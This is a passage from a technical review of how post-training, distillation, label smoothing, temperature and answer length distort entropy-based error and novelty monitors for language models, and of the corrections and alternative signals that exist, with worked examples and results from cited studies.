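They call these differences insignificant because the ranges of one standard deviation around the two averages overlap. But the standard deviation measures how much entropy varies between inputs. The uncertainty in each average is its standard error, which is below 0.003 nats with 10,000 test inputs, so the fall is far too large to be sampling noise. Wrong predictions still had higher entropy than right ones, but the gap in the neural network shrank from about 1.05 standard deviations to 0.72. Entropy therefore seems to have fallen substantially overall and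 also become somewhat worse at separating wrong predictions from right ones.

### Better-calibrated teachers

A student that copies an overconfident teacher exactly will be just as overconfident. Kim and colleagues therefore adjust the teacher before distillation. They first fine-tune it with an entropy bonus that applies mainly to examples it gets wrong or is unsure about, so that easy examples keep sharp probabilities. Then, whenever the teacher's top choice is wrong, they move some of that choice's probability to the correct label. If the teacher gives a wrong class 0.8 and the right one 0.1, their settings change these to 0.4 and 0.5.

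On Banking77, a dataset of bank customers' requests in 77 categories, the resulting student's confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.83 after ordinary distillation. Adjusting the teacher alone gave 0.90, and correcting its wrong top choices alone gave 0.88. The full method also raised the accuracy of the smaller of two student models from 81% to 91%, so part of the AUROC gain may come from a change in which errors remain, although the better ranking is still useful for error monitoring.

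Kim and colleagues also tested whether students trained on banking requests could detect requests from other sources. Their student reached AUROCs of 0.945 and 0.968 on two sets of general requests, slightly above the best competing method's 0.939 and 0.958. They do not report the teacher's AUROC, so we can't tell whether distillation improved or worsened detection.

### Label smoothing and the confidence penalty

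In ordinary classifier training, the target gives the correct label a probability of 1. Label smoothing takes away a small share, ε, and spreads it evenly over all K options:

target = (1 − ε) × correct label + ε/K for every option

With label smoothing of ε = 0.1 and ten options, the correct option has a target of 0.91 and each of the others has 0.01. A model that fits these targets exactly has an entropy of 0.50 nats even when the answer is certain. This floor rises with the number of options, to 1.01 nats for 1,000 options and 1.50 for a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, so an entropy threshold set on an unsmoothed model could flag every output.

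The confidence penalty has the same purpose as label smoothing, but it works by subtracting λ times the model's entropy from the training loss, which makes it the supervised-learning counterpart of an entropy bonus. Smoothing adds the divergence KL(uniform‖model), which heavily penalizes probabilities near zero, while the confidence penalty adds the reverse, KL(model‖uniform), which penalizes them much less. With ten options, a label known with certainty and λ = 0.1, the best model under the confidence penalty has an entropy of 0.004 nats, compared with 0.50 under smoothing with ε = 0.1. Setting λ and ε to the same value can therefore have very different effects on a monitor.

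Label smoothing can counter the overconfidence that instruction training causes in language models. In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) fine-tuned Llama, Mistral and Gemma models on three instruction datasets, with and without smoothing of 0.1. Smoothing improved calibration in every combination of model, training data and test they report, and accuracy barely changed. After training on the Tulu 3 instructions, expected calibration error on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell from 0.050 to 0.012 for Llama 3 8B and from 0.341 to 0.020 for Gemma 2 2B.

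The benefit of smoothing faded in Llama 3 models with 3 billion and 1 billion parameters. Huang, Lu and Zeng trace this to a lower limit that the architecture imposes on entropy. The final layer computes logits from an internal vector, and a shorter vector limits how far apart the logits can be. A small model with a large vocabulary therefore can't concentrate its probability as much, which leaves less overconfidence for smoothing to correct. This account does not fit well with the large gain for Gemma 2 2B, which is also small and has an even larger vocabulary. Huang, Lu and Zeng attribute that gain to the cap Gemma 2 places on its logits, but a cap should make extreme confidence harder.

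### Better calibration, worse ranking

In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) trained image models from scratch, varying only the amount of smoothing, and measured how well the models' confidence separated right predictions from wrong ones. Smoothing sometimes made the models more accurate, but it consistently made their confidence worse at identifying errors, and the effect grew with stronger smoothing.

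In the test most relevant to novelty, they mixed 40,000 ordinary photographs with about 51,000 sketches of the same kinds of object. The models had not trained on the sketches. They accepted the 10% of images on which the model was most confident. The table shows the results for ResNet-50, one of the models.

| Smoothing | Sketches among accepted images | Errors among accepted photographs | Errors among accepted sketches |
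|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| 0.1 | 18% | 2.3% | 17.8% |
| 0.2 | 25% | 3.3% | 24.1% |
| 0.3 | 26% | 3.8% | 27.4% |

The test sets each model's threshold to accept the same share of images, so a shift in confidence that kept the images in the same order would not change the table. The increases therefore came from a change in ranking. Smoothing moved unfamiliar images, including many that the model got wrong, up the confidence ranking. The test used the highest probability as its score rather than entropy, but Xia and colleagues found that other softmax-based scores behaved similarly.

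This is surprising at first, because smoothing lowers the highest target probability on every input without changing the order. A model that fit its targets equally well everywhere would keep the order too. Real models fit some inputs better than others, and Xia and colleagues show why this matters by comparing the training gradients with and without smoothing. The extra downward push on the highest logit is

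ε × (probability that the prediction is right − 1/K)

Suppose a model with 1,000 classes is equally confident about two images, but its prediction is 95% likely to be right on the first and 50% likely on the second. With ε = 0.1, label smoothing's downward push is 0.095 on the first and 0.050 on the second. Training therefore lowers the model's confidence almost twice as strongly on the image it is more likely to get right, so errors move up relative to correct answers when predictions are ranked by confidence.

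Xia and colleagues largely restored the ranking in smoothed models by dividing the logits by their overall size and using the highest result as the score, so smoothing had not destroyed the information. Their fix changes the score itself, not just the threshold. The language model study measured only calibration, so it is unclear whether smoothing during instruction training causes the same loss of ranking. A developer who adopts smoothing to lower calibration error could also weaken an error monitor.

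### Replacing the teacher in deployment

When a distilled model replaces its teacher, the monitor's threshold stays the same but its scores come from a different network. Distillation, like an entropy bonus, does not constrain the model's outputs on novel inputs, so a student that matches its teacher perfectly on the distillation data may still differ from it on those inputs.

A limited search found only one direct comparison of novelty detection in a teacher and its students. Nemani, Srijith and Kuśmierczyk (2025), in *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation*, used a teacher that averages Mistral 7B's predictions over many different prompts. They distilled it into two students that each need only one run. One student has an ordinary softmax output, and the other outputs a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how likely different sets of class probabilities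 are. All three models classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative, and the researchers measured how well total entropy separated those reviews from other text.

| Novel text | Teacher's AUROC | Softmax student | Dirichlet student |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| YouTube comments | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Yahoo questions | 0.90 | 0.83 | 1.00 |

The softmax student was better than its teacher on YouTube comments and worse on Yahoo questions. Both failed on film reviews, where they had lower entropy on novel text than on familiar text more often than not. The Yahoo results are hard to interpret because that task has ten classes instead of two, which raises the maximum entropy from 0.69 to 2.30 nats regardless of novelty.

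The Dirichlet student was better than its teacher at ranking novel text, which Nemani and colleagues attribute to side effects of the student's structure and training rather than to knowledge from the teacher. The student also had much higher entropy, averaging 0.60 nats on YouTube comments against the teacher's 0.25. An entropy threshold that worked for one would therefore not suit the other, even though their accuracy on the Amazon reviews was almost identical (95.8% and 95.9%).

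Unlike the distilled models that usually replace a large language model, the students in this experiment were the same size as the teacher's underlying model and chose labels instead of writing text. I found no study that replaced a large language model with a smaller distilled one, kept the monitor's threshold fixed, and measured both the monitor's alarm rate and its AUROC on novel prompts.

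## Can the effect be measured and corrected without retraining?

Developers can measure how much a setting distorts an entropy monitor by scoring the same inputs before and after changing the setting. They can then correct part of the distortion with little compute, using new thresholds to account for shifts in the overall entropy level and a fitted temperature to reduce average overconfidence. Changes in how the monitor ranks inputs are harder to correct. Subtracting a reference model's entropy might help, but this seems to be untested.

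### A test for confounding

The test needs a fixed set of familiar and novel inputs. The familiar inputs should be of the kind the model trained on, but not the training examples themselves, which it may have memorized.

1. Score all the inputs with the original model and settings, and choose a threshold that flags, say, 5% of the familiar ones.
2. Change one thing: α, β, the sampling temperature, the checkpoint, or a distilled student in place of its teacher.
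3. Score the same inputs again. Record the average entropy of each group, the AUROC, and the false alarm rate at the old threshold.

The invented numbers below show what the results might look like. They assume that scores in each group are roughly normally distributed, and the old threshold is 0.65 nats.

| Version (invented data) | Average entropy, familiar / novel | AUROC | False alarms, old threshold | Novel inputs caught, old threshold | Novel inputs caught, threshold reset to 5% false alarms |
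|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.40 / 0.70 | 0.92 | 5% | 64% | 64% |
| Larger α | 0.60 / 0.90 | 0.92 | 38% | 95% | 64% |
| Later checkpoint | 0.40 / 0.50 | 0.68 | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Distilled student | 0.10 / 0.13 | 0.66 | 0% | 0% | 15% |

The larger α causes a level shift. The false alarm rate rises to 38%, but a new threshold restores the original performance. The later checkpoint has a rank change, which an operator could easily miss because the false alarm rate is still 5%. Only the scores of novel inputs have fallen, and those inputs are rare in normal operation. The distilled student has both problems, so a new threshold makes the alarm fire again but catches only 15% of the novel inputs.

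The order of the inputs can change even when the AUROC does not, since some novel inputs may move up while others move down. The rank correlation between the old and new scores measures this directly. The test also needs enough inputs, because the standard error of an AUROC near 0.70 is about 0.037 with 100 inputs in each group and 0.012 with 1,000.

Temperature is the easiest setting to vary because changing it doesn't alter the weights. Comparing values of α or β requires training a separate model for each value, and preferably several, because runs with identical settings can also differ.

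For language models, it helps to run the test twice. In the first run, every version scores the same fixed answers, which isolates the change in probabilities. In the second, each version generates its own answers, as it would in deployment. If the monitor is meant to detect errors, the labels also change between versions, because a better model gets different questions wrong. Comparing only the questions that both versions get right or both get wrong removes this effect.

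### Controlling for answer length

Post-training often makes answers longer, which changes average token entropy even if the model's uncertainty about the facts stays the same. Suppose a one-word answer has an entropy of 0.80 nats. If the same word appears in a ten-token sentence whose other nine tokens have 0.05 nats each, the average drops to 0.125 nats.

Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, found that average token entropy tended to fall as answers got longer, although averaging is supposed to remove the effect of length. They fit a straight line that predicts the score from the length L, and keep only the difference:

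corrected score = score − (a + bL)

On translation tasks, where quality hardly depends on length, this raised the performance of average token entropy by about 0.08, on a scale where 0 means rejecting outputs at random and 1 means rejecting them ideally.

Length can also be a real warning sign. On grade-school maths problems, longer solutions were more often wrong, so removing the whole trend would discard useful information. For such tasks, Vashurin and colleagues use labelled examples to estimate how quality changes with length, then add that trend back. This also gained about 0.08 on the maths problems, though part of the gain may come from the labels. In a test for confounding, the line should be fitted to familiar inputs only. If novel inputs tend to get longer answers, a line fitted to both groups would remove some of the difference the monitor is supposed to detect.

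Length can distort the evaluation as well as the score. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) compared eight uncertainty scores using seven ways of grading answers. Some graders measure word overlap with a reference answer, so they can mark a long correct answer as wrong. A score that rises with length then seems to detect errors when it has only detected long answers. Under such graders, answer length alone was competitive with proper uncertainty scores, but it ranked last when a language model graded the answers.

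Santilli and colleagues also prove that this kind of shared bias distorts AUROC systematically, whereas grading errors unrelated to the score only add noise or pull AUROC towards 0.5. Language-model graders agreed best with human judgments on 450 answers, so they are the safer choice. But the grader should not be the model under test, because its grading errors could correlate with its uncertainty. Reporting the AUROC of length alone is an easy additional check.

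### Controlling for questions with many right answers

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) mentions the request "Name a composite integer in the range [1,100]", which it credits to Owain Evans. There are 74 right answers. A model that gives each with equal probability is never wrong, but its entropy is 4.3 nats.

If the novel test set contains more open-ended requests than the familiar set, entropy will seem to detect novelty when it only detects open-endedness. Both sets should contain the same share of open-ended requests, and the results should include a separate AUROC for requests with one right answer. For agents, the sets should be balanced in the number of states where several actions are equally good.

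Labelled data for this control already exist. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) uses three datasets with ambiguity labels: AmbigQA for text questions, Ambiguous VQA for questions about images, and AMBROSIA for requests that a model must turn into database queries.

A monitor can also use ambiguity as an input. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) adds a classifier that estimates whether a question is ambiguous, so the same uncertainty score can correspond to different risks of error. This improved error prediction on both ambiguous and unambiguous questions. Predicted ambiguity labels often worked at least as well as the true ones, so a deployed system would not need people to label its questions. This is one of the few corrections that can repair a rank change, because the classifier can change which questions the monitor ranks as riskiest.

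Vague questions need separate treatment because the model's entropy on them is often too low. *Why Don't You Know?* found that, for some models, confidence stated in words was better at detecting this kind of ambiguity.

### Reading raw logits at a fixed temperature

The simplest correction is to compute entropy from the raw logits at one fixed temperature, usually 1. For a given text, this removes the changes in score level and ranking that the sampling temperature causes. If the monitor also generates its own answers at fixed settings, the sampling temperature no longer affects which text it scores. Neither step corrects for α, β or distillation, because these change the logits themselves.

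### Resetting the threshold

After a level shift, developers can set a new percentile threshold from a sample of familiar inputs, without labels or novel examples.

Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that make few assumptions about the data, turns this into a guarantee. For n familiar scores and a target false alarm rate f, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − f), rounded up

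With 199 scores and a target of 5%, k is 190. If the next familiar input comes from the same source as the sample, its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 possible ranks. Ten of those ranks lie above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%.

The guarantee holds on average over possible samples. With a single sample of 199 scores, the long-run false alarm rate would typically be between 3.5% and 6.5%. With fewer than 19 scores, k is larger than n and no threshold can meet the target.

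A new threshold only works if the sample used to set it resembles the inputs in deployment. Suppose a threshold flags 2% of factual questions and 32% of open-ended requests. If the sample contains 10% open-ended requests, the overall false alarm rate is 5%. If half the requests in deployment are open-ended, the rate rises to 17%, although the model has not changed. Separate thresholds for the two kinds of request would prevent this.

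If developers keep the threshold current by recalculating it from live traffic, they can no longer detect a change from a rising alarm rate. A rule that always flags the top 5% of recent scores will flag 5% even when most of the traffic is novel.

The guarantee covers only false alarms, not detection. In the invented example, the later checkpoint meets the 5% false-alarm target exactly but misses 84% of novel inputs. The CoinRun agents that asked for help at the wrong moments also used percentile thresholds. A developer should therefore reset the threshold and remeasure the AUROC for every new checkpoint and prompt format.

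### One temperature for the whole model

Temperature scaling can correct overconfident probabilities by fitting a single temperature to labelled examples, minimizing cross-entropy. If a monitor's score is based on token probabilities, the fitted temperature can be used only for computing the score, so the model's answers stay the same.

In an early test, Kadavath and colleagues found that a chat model looked badly calibrated after reinforcement learning from human feedback. Dividing its logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three evaluations. For a choice between two options with a logit gap of 5, this lowers the model's confidence from 99.3% to 88.1%. They described the test as a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that a temperature cannot correct.

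Later results were less encouraging. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) measured confidence as the share of ten sampled answers that agreed. For GPT-4, temperature scaling reduced the calibration error on trivia questions only slightly, from 0.078 to 0.067. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the error fell from 0.445 to 0.334, which is still very large. Part of the reason may be that ten identical answers give a confidence of 1, which no temperature can lower.

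A single temperature also cannot correct opposite errors, such as those Nakkiran and colleagues found in reasoning models on easy and hard maths problems.

Temperature scaling can still change the ranking, particularly for scores that depend on sampled answers. Lamb and colleagues fitted a temperature for each of three chat models on each of three question sets, then sampled ten answers per question at that temperature. They judged correctness on a separate answer, as in the original semantic entropy protocol. The table gives the AUROC of semantic entropy for Qwen2.5-7B.

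| Question set | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | Fitted temperature | Separate temperature for each token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.833 | 0.755 | 0.849 | 0.834 |
| Natural Questions | 0.749 | 0.690 | 0.758 | 0.740 |
| SQuAD | 0.653 | 0.590 | 0.707 | 0.575 |

The fitted temperature gave the best detection on all three sets, although with some other ways of weighting the groups of answers it came slightly behind T = 0.5 on Natural Questions. The fitted temperatures were between 1.75 and 2.41, so detection was worst at T = 1 and better at both the lower and higher temperatures. More variety in the answers does not by itself explain this, because answers vary less at T = 0.5 than at T = 1.

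The fitted temperature also depends on the task. For the Llama model and the same semantic score, it was 1.26 on TriviaQA and 2.00 on Natural Questions. A temperature fitted on one kind of question may therefore be wrong for another, or for novel inputs, which by definition differ from the examples used for fitting.

### A temperature for each token

A single temperature applies equally to the word that carries the answer and the routine words around it. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) therefore trained a small extra layer that uses the model's internal state to set a temperature for each token. The table shows the expected calibration error for Llama 2 7B Chat.

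| Test | No scaling | One temperature | Temperature for each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.125 |
| TriviaQA | 0.221 | 0.187 | 0.069 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.507 | 0.492 | 0.197 |

The method never changes the order of the possible tokens at a given position, so the most likely token stays the same. But it gives different inputs different temperatures, so it can change how the inputs rank by uncertainty. In principle, it could therefore repair a change in that ranking or cause one.

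One result suggests that using a separate temperature for each token sometimes makes confidence worse at separating right from wrong answers. For Llama 2 13B Chat on TriviaQA, the calibration error was about the same with one temperature (0.065) as with a temperature for each token (0.061). But the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, was worse with a temperature for each token (0.200 compared with 0.185). The Brier score depends on both calibration and separation, so the separation probably got worse.

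Lamb and colleagues found that the method did worse than a single temperature for semantic entropy, as their results for Qwen show. They argue that it overfits to filler words, while a single temperature has to suit the whole answer. Xie and colleagues argue nearly the opposite, that filler words dominate the fit of a single temperature. The two studies used different models, training data and scores, so they do not settle which argument is right. For a monitor based on semantic entropy, the evidence favours a single temperature.

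### Calibrating without labels

Most of these corrections for overconfidence need examples with known answers, which are often scarce. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) uses agreement between answers instead. The model answers each unlabelled question twice, and the method records only whether the answers match. It then fits a step function that converts a confidence score into the expected rate of agreement. In deployment, the model answers only once.

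The step function never decreases as the score rises, so it can correct the level of the scores but cannot reverse their order. It also maps scores on the same step to the same value, which can erase small differences between them.

Zollo and colleagues report much better calibration across 36 combinations of reasoning models and question sets. They also give a mathematical guarantee that holds if deployment questions come from the same source as the calibration questions. The guarantee covers agreement, not correctness. This is a serious limitation for post-trained models, because Huang and colleagues found that a model often repeated the same false answer when it was confidently wrong. Such errors would receive high confidence because the repeated answers agree.

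### Subtracting the reference model's entropy

Some causes of high entropy, such as a question with many valid answers, affect a model both before and after reward training. A monitor could try to cancel them by running the reference model on the same input and subtracting its entropy:

difference = H(π) − H(π_ref)

Suppose the reference model's entropy is 1.61 nats on a question with five equally good answers. If reward training leaves those answers equally likely, the difference in entropy between the trained and reference models is zero, and the question no longer triggers an alarm just for being open-ended.

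The best policy under a KL penalty shows what remains after the subtraction. When the rewards are small compared with β, the difference is approximately

H(π\*) − H(π_ref) ≈ −Cov(ln π_ref(y), r(y))/β

where Cov is the covariance over the reference model's answers. The reference model's entropy cancels, but β and the rewards do not. The difference measures how much training has narrowed the model's answers to a particular prompt.

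The subtraction would detect novelty if training narrowed the answers to all familiar prompts by a similar amount and didn't change the answers to unfamiliar ones. Familiar prompts would then have clearly negative differences, while unfamiliar prompts would stay near zero. The method fails if the narrowing carries over to unfamiliar prompts. It also fails on training prompts where every answer earns the same reward, because their difference is also zero, so they look unfamiliar.

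The subtraction can also cancel a correct warning. If neither model has the information to answer a question, both may have an entropy of 1.61 nats. The difference is then zero, as it is for the question with five good answers.

When entropy collapses severely, subtracting the reference model's entropy from the post-trained model's gives a misleading score. Suppose the reference model has 0.2 nats on one prompt and 0.8 on another, while the post-trained model has 0.01 and 0.03. The differences are −0.19 and −0.77, so the second prompt gets the lower score even though both models are less certain on it. In effect, the monitor ranks prompts by the reference model's entropy in reverse. One possible remedy is to use familiar prompts to fit a prediction of the post-trained model's entropy from the reference model's, then keep the part the prediction doesn't explain, as in the correction for length.

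A limited search found no experiment that tests this subtraction as a novelty or error detector. The closest work, *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), uses the base model's confidence without subtracting anything. The post-trained model writes the answer, and the confidence score is the average probability that the base model gives to the same tokens. The table shows the expected calibration error on open questions for two of the three models tested.

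| Model and question set | Post-trained model's own confidence | Base model's confidence | One temperature fitted with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 0.173 | 0.031 | 0.023 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 0.453 | 0.246 | 0.046 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TriviaQA | 0.341 | 0.112 | 0.090 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Natural Questions | 0.556 | 0.316 | 0.130 |

The base model's confidence was much better calibrated, but a single temperature fitted with labels did better still. Tan and colleagues also trained a simple linear map that estimates the base model's internal state from the post-trained model's. This avoids running a second large model and keeps most of the improvement.

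The approach may not extend to models that reason at length. Zollo and colleagues found that confidence derived from a base model was poorly calibrated for the reasoning models they tested. This fits Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that base models become underconfident when they reason before answering.

Another option is to use the base model only while setting up the monitor. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) notes that replacing or averaging confidences requires the reference model for every input, whereas fitting a temperature requires it only once. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) fits the temperature by matching the post-trained model's probabilities to the base model's on unlabelled questions.

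Matching the post-trained model's confidence to the base model's on every question makes the post-trained model underconfident. When the two models choose different answers, the post-trained model has often improved, and the base model's low confidence in the new answer is misleading. The method therefore uses only questions on which the models agree. *SupportCal* (2026) also uses questions on which they disagree, but gives them less weight when the base model offers little support for the new answer. On medical and maths questions, this lowered the average calibration error in nearly all the configurations tested.

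These studies mainly address calibration, so they don't show whether a reference model can restore a damaged ranking. A developer could check this with little effort using the test for confounding. They would run both models on the same familiar and novel inputs, then compare the AUROC of the post-trained model's entropy, the reference model's entropy and the difference between them. If the reference model's entropy alone does as well as the difference, the subtraction adds nothing.

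## Do other signals or different training avoid the problem?

New thresholds and fitted temperatures use only the information already in a model's output distribution. If post-training has made the model as confident in invented answers as in correct ones, a monitor needs a signal from elsewhere, such as other models or the network's internal state, or developers need to change the training so that confidence better separates correct answers from wrong ones. Both approaches have detected wrong answers better than entropy in recent tests, but few of those tests used novel inputs.

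### Disagreement between separately trained models

Several models together can reveal uncertainty that a single confident model hides. For M models with distributions p₁ to p_M and average p̄, the split of total entropy into average entropy and disagreement is:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + (1/M) Σₘ KL(pₘ‖p̄)

Each divergence equals −H(pₘ) − Σᵢ pₘ(i) ln p̄(i). Averaging over the models turns the last term into H(p̄), and rearranging gives the formula. The formula's second term, the disagreement, equals the mutual information between the answer and the choice of model. The table shows this split, in nats, for two models that predict a coin toss.

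| Probability of heads (model 1, model 2) | Total entropy | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| The 0.9 and 0.1 models at T = 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.066 | 0.627 |

Total entropy is the same in every row, so only the disagreement term distinguishes shared doubt from conflicting certainty.

The last row shows that disagreement also depends on the sampling temperature. Halving T raises disagreement by 70% even though neither model's logits change, so a monitor should compute it from the raw logits.

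Disagreement between models handles questions with several good answers correctly if every model spreads its probability over those answers, but it fails if post-training has collapsed each model onto a different answer. For example, when asked to name a faction in the English Civil War, one model might always answer "Royalists" and another "Parliamentarians". Their disagreement would be 0.693 nats, although both are right.

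*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to finished answers, so the method needs no access to probabilities. A model's own spread is 1 minus the average similarity between its answers to a question. Its total uncertainty is 1 minus the average similarity between its answers and those of other models. Disagreement is total uncertainty minus the model's own spread. For example, suppose similarity is 1 for answers with the same meaning and 0 otherwise, and a model always gives the same wrong year. Its own spread is 0. If the other models give that year in 20% of their answers, its total uncertainty is 0.8, so the disagreement is also 0.8.

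One study tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different developer, on ten tasks. Sampling two answers from each model ranked errors better than sampling ten answers from one model. Among the 5% of answers with the least spread, where an extra signal was most needed, wrong answers had significantly higher disagreement between models than right ones. The method worked best on tasks with a single correct answer. It doesn't require more answers than ordinary sampling, but it does require running five models.

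### Models that share their mistakes

An ensemble needs members that make different errors. Hamidieh and colleagues warn that near-identical members, such as copies of one model with a little noise added, disagree little even when they are wrong. Copies of a single post-trained model may therefore share its overconfidence.

Models from different developers share mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models with no publicly known connection, one from Google and one from Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so disagreement may become less informative as models improve. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

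*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though on 98.4% of questions at least one model was right.

An alarm based on disagreement could still work where voting fails, because it doesn't have to identify the right answer. On almost every question that the best model got wrong, at least one other model gave a different answer. But weaker models also disagree with right answers, so an alarm triggered by any disagreement would go off constantly.

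### Distance from familiar hidden states

Another option is to look inside the network. Each layer passes on a list of numbers called a hidden state. A monitor can record the hidden states of familiar inputs, then measure how far a new one lies from them. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* defines using the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the familiar states:

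d(h) = √[(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)]

Dividing by the covariance gives more weight to deviations in directions where familiar inputs vary little. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.1. A state one unit from the mean along the first feature has a distance of 0.5, while a state one unit from the mean along the second has a distance of 10.

Measuring an input's distance from the training examples is the most direct of the alternatives for detecting novelty. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a safety filter for language-model software, computes an input's distance from its safe and its unsafe training examples and flags the input as novel if both distances exceed a threshold. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) monitors robots whose models turn images and instructions into movements. It computes a distance at each token position in the last layer and uses the largest.

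Some inputs are far from the reference only because they are rare in general. Relative Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by subtracting the distance from a broad collection of text. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) recommends treating both versions as measures of familiarity, not of confidence in an answer.

A distance computed on the prompt does not depend on sampling temperature, top-p sampling or the number of valid answers. It changes with the weights, though, so developers have to collect new reference states after post-training or distillation. Avoiding these confounders also doesn't guarantee better detection. Deep SVDD, a distance-based method, performed worse than simpler logit-based scores in about half of the YRC-Bench environments.

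Text length can confound hidden-state scores as well as entropy. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, tested several scores on small language models, treating normal messages as familiar and spam, jailbreak attempts or toxic text as anomalous. One score, based on the spread and drift of hidden states, separated spam from normal messages with an AUROC of 0.919. When Saghir compared only messages of similar length, the AUROC fell to 0.530. Another score measured the distance of nine layer-to-layer features from a normal reference, and its AUROC on spam stayed at about 0.85 after the same matching.

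That distance failed in another way on hate speech, where it ranked hateful messages as slightly more normal than ordinary ones (AUROC 0.444). The nine features did contain useful information, because a simple classifier trained on them with labelled examples reached 0.644.

This happens because a group's average squared distance from the reference equals the squared distance of its centre from the reference plus the group's spread around that centre. Suppose ordinary messages are centred on the reference with a spread of 9, and hateful messages are centred two units away with a spread of 3. The average squared distance is then 9 for ordinary messages but only 4 + 3 = 7 for hateful ones, even though the hateful messages' centre is farther away.

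The reversal also appeared in a separately planned test on ironic tweets, with an AUROC of 0.435. But of ten other evaluations, none showed a clear reversal and five gave AUROCs clearly above chance. Saghir counts text as anomalous if it differs from the monitor's reference, even if the model saw plenty of similar text in training, so these results concern unusual categories more than text that is new to the model.

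### Probes trained on hidden states

A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict something from a model's hidden states. A probe trained on answers labeled right or wrong can find whichever directions in the hidden state separate the two, regardless of where those directions lie relative to the average hidden state for familiar inputs.

Probes are promising for post-trained models because much of the overconfidence arises late in the network. Huang and colleagues converted the hidden state at each layer of Mistral-7B into output probabilities. For answers with a final probability of at least 0.95, the gap between the two highest logits stayed close to zero through about 85% of the layers, then grew past 4 in the last few. The gap changed in almost the same way for right and wrong answers, so measuring entropy at earlier layers would not solve the problem.

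A probe can use more than the gap between logits. Huang and colleagues trained probes to separate confident right answers from confident wrong ones after ten passes of DPO. The probes' AUROC rose from 0.735 at layer 8 to 0.804 at layer 31. Final-layer entropy had an AUROC of 0.686 on confident answers from the original post-trained Mistral model and 0.615 after standard DPO.

The gap between probes and entropy is only approximate because the tests used different sets of answers. The probe test's sample is also unclear. It is described as 2,000 confident errors per model, but one of the three models made only 1,480 such errors on the whole question set.

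The paper's main text says the probe result shows that the hidden states do not retain the correct answer, while its appendix says they still separate truth from falsehood. Both can be true, because a hidden state can indicate that an answer is doubtful without containing the correct one.

A probe is unaffected by the serving temperature and by some of the sharpening in the last layers, but it reproduces the flaws in its training labels. Some probes are trained to predict semantic entropy, which avoids the need to sample several answers. Such a probe would rate consistently repeated errors as safe, because semantic entropy is low when a model keeps giving the same wrong answer, a limitation that *Semantic Energy* (2025) also describes.

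### Expert-routing patterns

Many recent language models use a mixture of experts. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. Fonseca and colleagues tested whether this routing reveals errors in OLMoE, which has 64 experts per layer, and Gemma 4, which has 128 plus one that is always active. Both models select eight experts per token.

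Their signals include the entropy of the router's probabilities, the similarity of the selected experts' outputs and the effective number of experts used so far in the answer:

effective number = 1 / Σᵢ uᵢ²

where uᵢ is expert i's share of the use. Four experts with equal shares give 4, while shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 1.9.

Their detector, InnerExpert, feeds these signals, together with scores from hidden states and attention, into a small classifier. Another language model labelled the training answers by checking them against reference evidence. The table gives the average AUROC for detecting wrong answers across five question sets.

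| Signal | OLMoE | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Output entropy | 0.381 | 0.604 |
| Router entropy alone | 0.565 | 0.327 |
| Effective number of experts alone | 0.685 | 0.784 |
| Hidden-state variety, no labels | 0.817 | 0.722 |
| HaluNet, a trained detector without routing signals | 0.851 | 0.901 |
| InnerExpert, best version | 0.882 | 0.912 |

InnerExpert beats output entropy by a wide margin, but routing explains little of the gap. HaluNet, which learns from probabilities, entropy and hidden states, comes within 0.03 AUROC of InnerExpert on OLMoE and within 0.01 on Gemma. Most of the advantage over entropy therefore seems to come from training on labelled answers. Part of the gap on OLMoE also arises because entropy ranks answers in the wrong order more often than not, and reversing its sign would raise its average AUROC to 0.619.

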